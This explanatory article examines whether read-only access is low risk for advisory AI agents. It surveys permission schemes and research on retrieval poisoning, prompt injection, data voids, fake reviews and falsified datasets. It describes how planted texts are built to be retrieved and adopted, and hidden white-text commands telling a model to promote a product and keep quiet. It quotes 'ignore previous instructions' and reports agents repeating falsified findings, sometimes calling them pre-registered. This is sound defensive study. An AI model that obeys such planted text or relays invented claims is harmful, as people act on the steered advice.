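# Is read-only access low risk for AI agents that advise people?

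## What read-only access means and why it is rated low risk

Read-only access lets an AI agent search, open and query sources without changing any outside system. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, works through a task in several steps and calls tools such as a search engine or a database. Write access, by contrast, lets an agent change something outside itself, for instance by sending, buying, editing or deleting. Companies and public bodies that publish rules for agents usually rate reading as less risky than writing, and some products let an agent read without asking anyone first.

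Suppose an agent can search the web and recommend a food supplement but cannot buy one. A man who sleeps badly asks it which magnesium product to take. The agent runs a few searches, opens some pages and names a brand, and he orders it that evening. The seller may have written one of those pages for agents to find and included invented test results. The pills may be overpriced or useless, or they may interact badly with a medicine he takes. The agent changed nothing outside itself and stayed within its permissions, so any harm came from what he did with the advice.

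### How an advisory agent works

An advisory agent is an AI system that gathers information with tools and gives a person a recommendation, but leaves the action to them. The model turns the person's question into one or more search queries. A search engine or database then selects texts to give the model, a step called retrieval. The software pastes those texts, or extracts from them, into the model's context window, which is the text from which the model produces its next output. The window already contains the developer's instructions and the person's question.

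The model then either calls another tool or writes an answer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a loop in which the program keeps running the model until it returns a message without a tool call, hits an error, or reaches a limit on the number of turns. For an advisory agent, the message without a tool call is the recommendation. The person reads it, perhaps opens a link or two, and decides what to do.

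A model receives everything in its context window as text, whoever wrote it. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, warn that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email. Such a hidden instruction is called a prompt injection. The supplement seller could hide a line telling any AI reader to recommend the brand and ignore its rivals. The seller can also publish false claims without any hidden instruction, and the model may take them as evidence.

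Planted content is text that someone publishes so that agents will read it and favour the publisher's aim. Retrieval poisoning is the addition of such text to the sources from which an agent retrieves. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is a broader and often respectable trade that shapes web content so that AI assistants mention or recommend something. GEO can be honest, as when a manufacturer sets out its doses clearly, or deceptive, as when it invents customer reviews. Both kinds succeed easily in a data void, a search term for which few or no reliable pages exist, because a new page easily ranks first. The name of a brand launched last month is likely to be a data void.

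### Reading in permission schemes

A permission scheme determines which tool calls an agent can make freely and which need a person's approval. In its guide, OpenAI separates "data" tools, such as web search and reading PDFs, from "action" tools, such as sending emails or updating records. It advises developers to give each tool one of three risk ratings, from low to high. The factors include whether the tool can change anything or only read, whether its effects can be undone, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can pause the agent for a check or bring in a human. The guide's examples of actions that need a human are cancelling orders, authorizing large refunds and making payments. A public web search would probably rate low on every factor.

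Working products also treat read-only access as low risk. According to Anthropic's manual page *Configure permissions*, the coding agent Claude Code can read files without approval but generally needs approval to run shell commands or change files. The newer *Tools reference* describes an automatic classifier that now decides most approval requests on several paid plans, but in manual mode, reading files inside the working folder still triggers no request. In the Model Context Protocol, a developer can mark a tool as read-only, and software that trusts the developer's server may then skip the confirmation dialog.

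In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, Huang (2025) revises a matrix from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to score the risk of AI agents. Read-only agents score 1, write-only agents 2 and agents with both permissions 3, and this is multiplied by a score from 1 to 3 for autonomy. The results do not always match Huang's own judgement. A read-only agent that watches payments for fraud around the clock scores 3 (1 × 3), while an agent that writes only with human approval scores 2 (2 × 1). Huang nevertheless calls the fraud agent "inherently lower risk" than the other because it cannot modify anything.

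None of these schemes comes closer than that to treating reading as safe in itself, and Huang does not call it harmless. AWS had labelled its lowest, read-only tier "No Agency". Huang objects that such an agent still chooses which sources to open and makes decisions about "relevance and prioritization". A planted page is meant to influence those choices. Yet the risks Huang then lists for read-only agents all concern data (leaks, privacy violations, and the mapping of an organization's systems for a later attack) and do not include bad advice.

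Microsoft's July 2026 advice on least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions its task requires) recommends separate roles for reading and writing, with extra approval for deleting, exporting or changing privileges. It also describes how a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job looks read-only, then grants more access than it meant to as the job grows to include fixing what the agent finds.

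Several schemes do take into account where the text comes from. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends widening access in phases and keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also warns that web search can bring injected commands into the model's context, and says agents should consider how trustworthy a source is. The Model Context Protocol has a separate "open world" flag for tools that reach outside parties, and its maintainers suggest that software scrutinize what these tools return. A web search tool is both read-only and open-world by those definitions, so a search may run without a confirmation dialog even though its results warrant scrutiny.

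In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gives security officers four questions to ask about any proposed agent: what untrusted content it takes in, what it can do and on whose behalf, how far the damage could spread, and how much of its behaviour they can observe. On permissions, Clinton says only that "Read-only is a different concern from read/write." If an agent takes in no untrusted content, Clinton puts the agent-specific risk near zero. That rating doesn't cover an agent that searches the open web for supplements, because almost everything it takes in is untrusted.

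Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives the most explicit breakdown. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and reading affects both. Under impact, an agent that can only read from a database "cannot impact the database", which is true but covers only damage to the database. Reversibility is a factor only for agents that can modify something. Under likelihood, access to the open web raises an agent's risk because it exposes the agent to prompt injection. The supplement agent is therefore rated as fairly likely to go wrong but able to do little damage. Another factor, how much error the field of use can tolerate, could raise its rating. An assessor who thought about health advice might well apply that factor, but the read/write factor would not prompt them to think about it.

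One of the framework's own case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, divides permissions differently from the framework. CodeBuddy can read local files without approval, but by default it must ask before fetching anything from the web.

The low rating covers many tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into perception (accessing and reading data, including internet search), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing an outside environment). Perception tools made up 50.6 percent of the collection but only 31.7 percent of downloads. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026, which helps explain why writers of permission schemes worry mostly about actions. The downloads come largely from developers and exclude the connectors built into consumer chatbots, so they are weak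 evidence of how often ordinary people take advice from an agent that reads. Stein describes agents without action tools as limited in their "direct impact", but acknowledges that an agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its users.

### The case for the low rating

The best argument for rating read-only access low risk is that software outside the model enforces the limit, so it holds whatever the model does. Even if a planted page took over the supplement agent completely, the agent could not place an order, make a payment or delete a file, because it has no tool for any of these. Stein notes that an agent can act on malicious instructions only if it has tools to act. IMDA advises organizations to prefer hard limits of this kind to instructions in a prompt, which a model may fail to follow. Few other safety properties of an agent are as easy to check, since a list of its tools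 shows whether it can buy anything but not how good its future advice will be.

Mistakes are also easier to undo. A person can discard a bad answer, ask again or consult someone else, whereas a payment or an email to an outside party is hard to take back. Dayos, an automation company that appears in the Singapore framework, scored each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review it. Its agent resolves password resets without an engineer and does not touch production deployments.

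Human involvement is another reason for the low rating. IMDA describes a range of human involvement, and at the most cautious end the agent proposes and the human operates. An advisory agent works this way by design, since it can do nothing consequential until somebody agrees with it. Banks already rely on this. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, and the case study lists the fact that their outputs are "advisory and subject to human validation" as one of the safeguards.

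The damage from a single read-only call is also limited, because the search leads to one answer for one person, who then acts at human speed. An agent with write access can make hundreds of changes before anyone checks them, and IMDA warns that this speed makes it hard for overseers to step in before the harm is done.

Another reason to rate reading as low risk is that approval requests use up attention, and people who see too many start approving them without looking. If an agent had to ask before opening each of forty pages, its user would be too worn down to notice that the forty-first request was to transfer money. Letting agents read without approval saves the user's scrutiny for the actions that need it most. The man with insomnia could also have searched the web himself and met the same dishonest seller. Reading can be rated low risk without being safe, because it is less dangerous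 than writing and reviewing it is a poor use of people's limited attention.

### The premise about the person

The technical part of this argument is sound and covers the agent's own actions. The rest depends on the person catching bad advice, an assumption that supporters seldom state.

An answer on a screen is reversible until someone acts on it, but swallowing a pill, signing a lease or going a month without proper treatment can't be undone. The limit on damage has a similar weakness. Each call reaches one person, but a single planted page can enter the answers of everybody who asks a similar question. Leaving the decision to a human protects the person only if they can tell when a recommendation has been steered.

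To do that, he would need to know that the seller wrote the page, or know enough about magnesium to doubt it. He asked the agent because he lacked that knowledge. He also has less information than someone who is asked to approve an action. When a coding agent asks to delete a folder, the user can see which folder it is and judge the deletion directly. A recommendation comes with reasons, but the user mostly doesn't see the pages behind it or the pages that the search engine passed over.

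The premise is much safer in some settings than in others. The reviewers at Bank of Singapore have professional training, the client's documents and a duty to check. An employer can also track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, as IMDA recommends, since a very low rate may mean that they are rubber-stamping. A man ordering pills at home has none of these safeguards. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, warns of automation bias, in which people trust an automated system too much because it has worked well before. The ministry was discussing oversight of agents that act, but a record of good recommendations would create the same bias towards an advisory agent and weaken the person's check on its advice, which may be the last safeguard left.

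### From planted page to loss

Influence harm is loss that a person or group suffers because steered advice changed a decision. If the man would have bought the same pills anyway, the planted page caused him no influence harm, however dishonest it was.

Influence harm differs from data leaks, the risk security teams usually have in mind when they worry about agents that read. In a data leak, an attacker's text makes the agent collect private information and send it out. The attacker needs the agent to have private data and an outgoing channel, but doesn't need the victim to decide anything. Clinton therefore recommends restricting the addresses an agent can contact, so that it can't send stolen data to the attacker. This does little against influence harm, because the attack reaches the user through the agent's ordinary answer and the agent may hold no private data.

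A planted page must pass through four stages before it causes influence harm. The figures below are invented to illustrate how the measures work if 1,000 people ask the agent about magnesium.

| Stage | What happens | Measure | Supplement example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Retrieval puts planted content before the model | Exposure rate: the share of queries in which planted content reaches the model | The seller's page reaches the model in 200 of 1,000 queries: 20 percent |
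| Adoption | The agent's answer favours what the page promotes | Adoption rate: the share of exposed queries with such an answer | The agent recommends the brand in 50 of those 200: 25 percent |
| Uptake | The person follows the advice | Uptake effect: the change in the share of people who choose an option, caused by the steered advice | 30 percent buy the brand after steered advice, against 10 percent after honest advice: 20 percentage points |
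| Loss | The changed decision costs somebody something | Influence harm, in money, health or another unit | The price of the pills, and any harm from taking them |

Each stage can fail independently. A search engine may rank the page too low for the model to find, or the model may read the page and give it little weight. The man may ask his pharmacist before buying the pills. Or he may buy them, find them useless and lose only a small amount of money.

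The premise that people catch bad advice puts the uptake effect close to zero, meaning that people rarely act on such advice. If that is right, the low rating holds even when planted pages often reach agents and agents often repeat them. But if people mostly do what the agent suggests, the defence has to come from keeping planted pages away from agents or stopping agents from repeating them, and the lack of a "buy" tool doesn't ensure either.

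## How planted content gets into what an agent reads

Planted content can't affect an agent's advice until retrieval puts it in the model's context window. Researchers first studied this step on fixed collections of documents, where a handful of planted texts controlled the answers almost every time. Anyone can publish on the open web, but a page has to outrank many others before an agent sees it.

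### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using texts retrieved from a database. The retriever turns the question and every stored text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and gives the model the *k* texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

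Suppose an attacker wants the model to give answer *R* to question *Q*. The planted text *P* has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition, which corresponds to exposure, is that *P* is among the *k* texts the retriever picks for *Q*. The generation condition, which corresponds to adoption, is that *P* leads the model to answer *R*. Zou and colleagues checked the generation condition by giving the model *P* without any other retrieved texts, reasoning that a text that works alone will probably still work among others.

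The retriever has to pick a planted text, and the text then has to get the model to give the attacker's false answer. When Zou and colleagues planted copies of the question itself, the retriever picked them practically every time, but the model gave the false answer in only 3 percent of cases because the copies contained no answer. Text optimized to force the false answer out of the model worked in only 2 percent of cases because the retriever never picked it. So they built each planted text from a part that resembled the question and a part that stated the false answer. They added five such texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia, and Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97 percent of 100 test questions.

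The attacker had a large advantage in that test. The retriever passed five texts to the model and the attacker had planted five, so planted texts filled about 96 percent of the places and the model saw almost nothing that contradicted them. The questions also had short factual answers, such as the name of a company's chief executive, and PaLM 2 is now several generations old. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack, CorruptRAG, that plants only one text per question. That text normally shares the context with real ones, but CorruptRAG still outperformed earlier attacks on several datasets.

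### Closed stores and the open web

Both attacks work only if the attacker can add texts to the store. That is hard with a closed store, such as a bank's client files or a hospital's treatment guidelines, because the attacker needs an insider, a stolen password, or a way to alter a source that the store copies from. Wikipedia is one such source, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that a malicious editor could alter 6.5 percent of its documents. The owner of a closed store can at least restrict who adds documents and check what they add.

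It is easy to publish a page on the open web but hard to get search engines to rank it highly. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that this difficulty sustains a search engine optimization industry worth more than $80 billion a year. Agents make ranking harder still because they write their own search queries and vary them from one run to the next, so a publisher can't know which words to match.

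A publisher can avoid the ranking problem by writing on a page that already ranks well. Forums, question-and-answer sites, blog platforms and wikis accept text from almost anyone with an account, and their pages rank well because of the host site's reputation. A comment in a popular forum thread about sleep might reach the man with insomnia even if the seller's own website never would.

Agents read a lot of these pages. For *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) collected the top ten usable search results for each of 225 Chinese consumer queries. User-written pages held first place in 52.4 percent of queries, about twice their share at rank 2 (25.3 percent) or rank 3 (23.6 percent), and 74 percent of queries had at least one in the top three. The true shares may be higher, because Luo and Chen counted unclassified sites as commercial. If all of those sites were user-written, the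 first-place figure would be 66.7 percent. In FORGE, their experiment with fake products, a single altered page had little effect unless it ranked first.

The Chinese share across all ten places was 23.2 percent, and English-language searches give a similar figure. Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions through three open-source deep-research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), which break a question into many searches and write a report with citations. Between 17 and 23 percent of the addresses the agents retrieved through Google led to user-written pages, more than half of them on Reddit.

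Commercial products vary much more. On the same questions, user-written pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but 0.4 percent (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. A model can read a page without citing it, so OpenAI's product may take in more forum text than its citations indicate.

### One page, many questions

A single page can reach even an agent that runs dozens of searches, because those searches can keep returning the same pages. Zhang and colleagues found that OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for all 11 questions in a group that compared two vacuum cleaners, and that STORM retrieved one page for 16 of 33 related questions.

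To measure exposure, the researchers intercepted search results on their way to the agent and added about 13 promotional words to the entry for one popular user-written page. They did not change the live web, and the agent received the added words only if its own search returned that page. The words reached OmniThink in 57 percent of runs, Co-STORM in 61 percent and STORM in 76 percent. When the researchers altered the entries for three pages instead of one, the words reached STORM in 87.5 percent of runs.

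Several choices in the design favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues picked topics on which people rely on forums, and each group was mostly rephrasings of one to three questions. They also targeted the page each agent had already retrieved most often. A real comment would have to get past the forum's moderators, and the search engine would have to select it for the short extract shown with each result. The extract was not essential, though, because in a variant that gave the agents whole Reddit threads, text at the end of three threads still reached them in 36 to 76 percent of runs.

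Exposure depended heavily on the topic. It was close to zero for questions about supplements for weight loss and muscle building, where few user-written pages came up repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities' sites and others like them dominate these results. They also tested 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, all about compounds with little or no good evidence behind them. The planted text reached the agent 21.5 percent of the time for these questions. Someone who asks about magnesium is therefore probably better protected than someone who asks about an unapproved peptide, since most of the available information about the peptide may be forum posts.

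### Hidden commands on the web

The share of user-written pages indicates how much of an agent's reading strangers could alter, but they may have altered far less. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) counted one kind of alteration, prompt injections, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of a public web archive from October 2025, for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in every million. Results from two internet-scanning services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70 percent were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as headers and comments in the code.

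Most of these commands had little to do with selling anything. Site operators had placed 80.6 percent of the commands in the archive, and 1.8 percent came from user comments. The most common one told the model to return random numbers. About 4,000 of the total were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to detect AI visitors, and about 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation. Models rarely followed them. In 5,200 trials across 13 models, compliance peaked at 8 percent, when smaller models received a page as plain text, and stayed around 1 percent or below when the page kept its structure.

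The crawl could find only commands that used known phrases. It would miss a fake review that contained no command, so it can't be used to estimate how much ordinary false content agents read.

### Data voids

A new page has the best chance of being read by an agent when no other page covers the same topic. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools already cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited the concept within a week, but the tools did not pick up most of the other topics the researchers planted. Nobody else had written about the concept, which may explain part of the difference. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes an invented disease that spread in much the same way, even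 though one of the fake papers about it stated that it was made up.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, imagine a parent who asks a chatbot whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. The name is invented, so every page about it comes from its promoter. On an ordinary results page, the parent might notice an odd mix of blogs with no familiar sites, but the chatbot's fluent summary hides those signs.

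To see how often this works, Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids, including the term "algorithmic sanctuary zones" and a claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They published one page about each and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page turned up in 31 percent of answers. When a tool cited or used the page, it added a warning only 26.8 percent of the time. Sceptical questions did slightly better than excited ones, but neither the tone nor the tool made a large difference.

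Many pages went unseen even with no competition. The researchers put 41 of the 56 pages on an established website or on new sites they submitted to Google, and these appeared in 42.3 percent of answers. They left the other 15 for search engines to find on their own, and the two averages imply that those pages almost never appeared.

These rates apply only to people who already use the planted term or claim. Guerra and colleagues assumed that somebody had primed the user, for instance by praising Ulvexa in a parents' forum, and they did not test broad questions about which supplements are safe for children. The magnesium seller's page has the same limit. It may come first when someone types the brand's name, but it might not when someone asks about magnesium in general, as the man with insomnia did.

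### A planted dataset

Planted content can also reach an agent through public data repositories, since anyone can upload a file and a narrow topic may have only a few datasets. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether AI agents doing research would find a falsified dataset and repeat its conclusions.

The researchers started from a real dataset on each of five topics: immigration and fertility in Europe, hiring discrimination, police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on motivation. For each topic, they made one falsified version that contradicted the real finding and another that exaggerated it, and they wrote misleading descriptions of the data. They hosted the files on platforms such as GitHub and Kaggle, in repositories that they made look public but kept private so that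 no outsider would download the files.

The experiment tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each agent received its research question in three phrasings, from one neutral sentence to a long request for critical analysis, none of which mentioned a dataset. Every combination was run five times, for a total of 450 runs.

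The agents retrieved the falsified dataset in 84.22 percent of runs. The final report presented the false finding without any caveat in 49.56 percent of runs, and the agent flagged the manipulation in only 6 percent. Falsified data that contradicted the real finding worked about as well as data that exaggerated it. Some agents made the falsified data look more credible than its own description did by claiming it came from a pre-registered study. Others criticized the methods behind the genuine dataset. Gemini CLI presented false conclusions without a caveat most often, in 62.0 percent of its runs, followed by Claude Code (55.3 percent) and Codex (31.3 percent).

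The attack fell short of full success in the other half of the runs, 227 in all. In nearly a third of these (71), the agent never retrieved the falsified dataset, so those runs don't show resistance to the manipulation. Agents flagged the manipulation in only 27 runs. In most of the rest, they retrieved the dataset and didn't flag it, but either didn't repeat its finding or added a caveat. Longer, more critical prompts made the attack less successful but didn't improve detection. Gyevnár and colleagues conclude that the prompt changed which dataset an agent retrieved and did not help it recognize a falsified one. An agent that avoids the attack by finding different data has no protection if its next search turns up the planted file.

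A real upload might not reach 84 percent, since it would have to stay online and rank well in the platform's search. The figure also comes from tasks in which the agent needed data and had few places to look.

A second set of 450 runs tested two defences. Instructions to behave like a rigorous, sceptical scientist cut false conclusions stated without caveats to 16.67 percent, although the agents still used the falsified data in 80.7 percent of those runs. The other defence was a provenance audit, which checks where data came from and whether it is plausible. The agent had to look for papers citing the dataset and other signs that people use it, search for statistical anomalies, compare related datasets, and consider that someone might have tampered with the file. With the audit, false conclusions without caveats fell to zero, detection rose to 77.33 percent, and use of the falsified data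 fell to 40 percent.

### What keeps planted content out

Competition from real pages is the most general protection, and it requires nothing from the agent's developer. Guerra and colleagues tied one of their invented claims to a heavily covered news story, the Epstein files, and the planted page appeared in 11.1 percent of answers, about a third of the overall rate. They acknowledge that one topic is only an anecdote, but the result fits the near-zero exposure that Zhang and colleagues found for weight-loss supplements. However, people often turn to an agent because they can't find much on a subject themselves, and this protection is weak on such subjects.

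The type of retriever also affects how often planted content reaches the model. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) built two small collections of review pages, one about taxi drivers and one about jeep tours. Each collection had nine or ten pages, and two of them contained planted reviews. They compared BM25, a standard method that scores pages by the words they share with the query, with a dense retriever, which compares embeddings. The table shows how often at least one planted page reached the model, alongside the expected rate for a random draw from the same collections.

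| Pages retrieved per query | BM25 (keywords) | Dense (embeddings) | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1% | 21% |
| 3 | 89% | 5% | 56% |
| 5 | 98% | 70% | 81% |

Keyword search favoured the planted pages, while the dense retriever ranked them below most of the others. An attacker who writes for dense retrievers could probably erase this large difference. Zou and colleagues' planted texts filled nearly every place in dense retrievers' results because each text contained the question. With both methods, exposure to planted content rose as the agent read more pages.

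Developers can also filter by source. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-written platforms in Co-STORM, which reduced its sources from 12.5 to 10.2 per question and its average quality score from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The drop in quality looks small, but they caution that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes. Blocking forums also removes honest first-hand experience, and it doesn't block a seller's own website. A list of approved sources would exclude such sites and make the open web something like a closed store again, but the agent would lose everything else that isn't on the list.

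Zhang and colleagues tried three detectors that flag unnatural wording, a common defence against poisoned document stores. The detectors did poorly. The entries with planted text read more smoothly than the genuine forum posts, so such a filter would have removed the genuine posts first.

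## How false content becomes a recommendation

A planted page that reaches the model may not change its answer. The adoption rate, which is how often such a page does change the answer, depends largely on what the model learned about the subject in training and whether it can check the new claim against anything else. Researchers usually measure this rate by giving the model the false content directly, so their results apply only once retrieval has returned such content.

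### A fictitious camera

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search engine. They set up 50 dummy pages on their laboratory's website to advertise fictitious products, then asked Copilot to choose between fictitious cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. With ordinary advertising copy, Copilot recommended a fictitious camera in 34.0 percent of answers and a real one in 57.9 percent. When the researchers added text aimed at the model, the share recommending a fictitious camera rose to 59.4 percent.

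Most of their attacks were prompt injections. One page had instructions for the model, in tiny white letters that a human visitor wouldn't notice, to mention only that camera and keep the message secret. Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024, so 59.4 percent is not a current rate.

Plain advertising for a nonexistent camera led Copilot to recommend it in 34.0 percent of answers. This figure is the more relevant one for advice today, because blocking hidden commands wouldn't lower it. The test did make this easier, because the dummy pages ranked too low to appear in a normal search and the queries therefore told Copilot to look at the laboratory's site.

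In another experiment, Nestaas and colleagues hid a command to promote a fictitious newspaper on a page separate from the newspaper's own. Copilot followed the command at most 25 percent of the time, but in 80 percent of those cases its answer never mentioned the page with the command. A user who followed the links in such an answer would have found nothing suspicious.

### A restaurant query in FORGE

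Luo and Chen built FORGE (Fake Online Recommendations in Generative Environments) to measure adoption of planted text that contains no commands. They had in mind a real case that China Central Television's annual consumer rights programme exposed on 15 March 2026, in which companies seeded fake reviews online and got a fake brand into the top recommendations of Chinese AI assistants within hours.

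One query in FORGE is for the five barbecue restaurants in Shenzhen most worth visiting. Luo and Chen sent it to a commercial search service, discarded broken pages and video sites, and saved the first ten usable pages in their original order. They identified the restaurant that each page mainly discussed. A language model proposed candidates, a set of rules added others, and a human reviewer made the final choice. The reviewer was necessary because the model's best guess for one barbecue page was "Hong Kong", when the restaurant was called Lixiaotai BBQ.

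The researchers replaced the main restaurant's name on each of the top three pages with the same invented name. They kept the web addresses, the ranking and all the surrounding text, and didn't change the other seven pages. They then gave a model the ten pages, the question and a short instruction to recommend something and give brief reasons. They counted the model as adopting the fake if the invented name appeared in the answer a user would see, but not if it appeared only in the model's hidden reasoning.

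Checking answers for the invented name is a reliable way to count recommendations. In 275 trials with unaltered pages, no answer contained an invented name. In the main test, 99.0 percent of the answers that counted as adoption included the invented name in their numbered list of recommendations, and the researchers found no real warnings against it among the answers they inspected.

However, the swap gives the fake restaurant all the praise a real one earned. Nothing in the reviews reveals the change, and the model couldn't search for more information. A person who had never been to Shenzhen and had only those ten pages would probably make the same mistake. FORGE therefore mainly tests whether a model knows a market well enough to doubt an unfamiliar name.

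### How often models recommended the fake

FORGE covers 225 products, 15 in each of 15 categories. With the top three pages altered, the 12 models recommended the fake brand in 42.7 percent of cases on average. Gemini 3 Flash did so least often (13.3 percent) and Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral, most often (73.8 percent). Larger models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the fake brand in 40.4 percent of cases, about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

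The category mattered about as much as the model. The average rate was 81.7 percent for dining but 22.8 percent for phones and PCs. Supplements came third, at 60.0 percent, just behind personal services. If the magnesium seller controlled the top three pages, the man with insomnia would have a better than even chance of seeing the brand in his answer.

It might not be the brand he chose, though. FORGE's queries ask for five recommendations, and a fake in fifth place counts as much as one in first. The models usually ranked the fake highly. It came first in 57 percent of the answers that included it and in the top three in 84 percent. Nobody in the experiment read the lists or bought anything, so these rates don't measure how many people would have followed the advice.

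Most sellers would struggle to control three of the top results. Luo and Chen varied the number of altered pages in tests on six open-weights models, which anyone can download. With one altered page in first place, adoption rates ranged from 2 to 27 percent, depending on the model. With that page in any lower position, average rates were only 1 to 4 percent. Rates ranged from 16 to 64 percent with three altered pages and from 44 to 100 percent with all ten altered. These tests used only digital products, the group in which models were hardest to mislead, so one page about restaurants or supplements might mislead them more often.

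The name swap was also a fairly weak attack. On a smaller set of 75 products, Luo and Chen compared it with two alternatives, again on three pages. On average, the models recommended the fake in 38 percent of cases after the swap, 25 percent when a promotional paragraph was added to the real page, much as a forum comment would be, and 78 percent when an invented review replaced the whole page. Luo and Chen suggest that the added paragraphs were less effective because the models went back to the real brands still on the page. GPT-5.4 never recommended the fake after reading an added paragraph, but did so in 69 percent of cases after reading whole fake reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model for which the invented reviews worked less well than the swap.

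A smaller English version gave the same order of categories, with 43 percent for smartphones, 58 percent for skincare and 87 percent for restaurants in San Francisco. Individual models' rates sometimes differed greatly between the two languages. Gemini 3 Flash, the most resistant model in Chinese, went from 7 percent on Chinese phone queries to 70 percent on English ones. Such jumps are uncertain because the English version had only ten products per category, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that did well in one language is safe in another.

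Multiplying any of these rates by an exposure rate from another experiment would not give a valid estimate of how often people get steered advice. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, promotional words reached agents in more than half of runs, but the questions were different and the words usually arrived in a short extract. That is a much weaker exposure than three altered pages at the top of the results.

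Assistants also adopt false content that no experimenter planted. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 health questions with and without web search. Search reversed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of them, often because anecdotes and low-quality pages led it to accept a risky or unproven treatment. The researchers also describe a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page on GitHub. The code exposed the developer's private key, which led to a loss of about $2,500, although ChatGPT had only answered a question.

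### What the model already knows

To find out why dining was so much worse than phones, Luo and Chen asked the six open-weights models for five recommendations on each topic without giving them any pages. They then measured how far the models agreed. For two lists of brands *A* and *B*, they divided the number of brands on both lists by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of names two models share divided by the number of distinct names they give. If each model names five phone makers and four match, J is 4/6, or 0.67. If each names five restaurants and only one matches, J is 1/9, or 0.11. Adoption rates tended to be lower in categories where the models agreed more (a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories). Models probably agree on phone makers because their training data repeatedly mentioned the same few companies. That training gives a model a reason to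 doubt an unknown phone brand but not an unknown barbecue restaurant.

Fifteen categories is a small sample, and the categories differ in other ways too. But an experiment that changed only the brand name supports the same explanation. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) gave four models sets of five product pages from the Italian market and asked the models to rank them. The models ranked a page lower under an invented brand than under its real one, even though the facts on it were identical. Rewriting the page in a style meant to appeal to AI search made almost no difference to its rank.

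This protection is easy to break, however. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When the price, rating, reviews and ingredients were identical, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. But the models used the familiar name mainly to break ties. Chu and Hou estimate that in head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand needed a rating only 0.075 stars higher to win half the time.

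Invented evidence also led the models to recommend an unknown brand. With equal specifications, the unknown brand won 73.3 percent of the time when its description cited a fabricated clinical trial or similar authority, against about 4 percent without the claim. Ordinary sales pressure, such as a low-stock warning, raised its win rate only to 11.6 percent. The magnesium seller therefore gains more from inventing test results than from adding a countdown clock. The advantage mostly disappeared when all nine unknown brands made the same kind of claim, and the models chose the real brand in 93.8 percent of trials.

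Relying on familiar names also disadvantages honest newcomers, because a good restaurant that opened last month is as unfamiliar to the model as one that doesn't exist.

### Reasoning and invented praise

Luo and Chen found that two small open-weights models adopted false content more often when their reasoning was switched on. The questions and pages were the same in both conditions. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B's adoption rate rose from 38.7 to 56.9 percent and GLM-4.6V-Flash's from 71.6 to 80.4 percent. Because each model was compared with itself, differences in size or training can't explain the increases.

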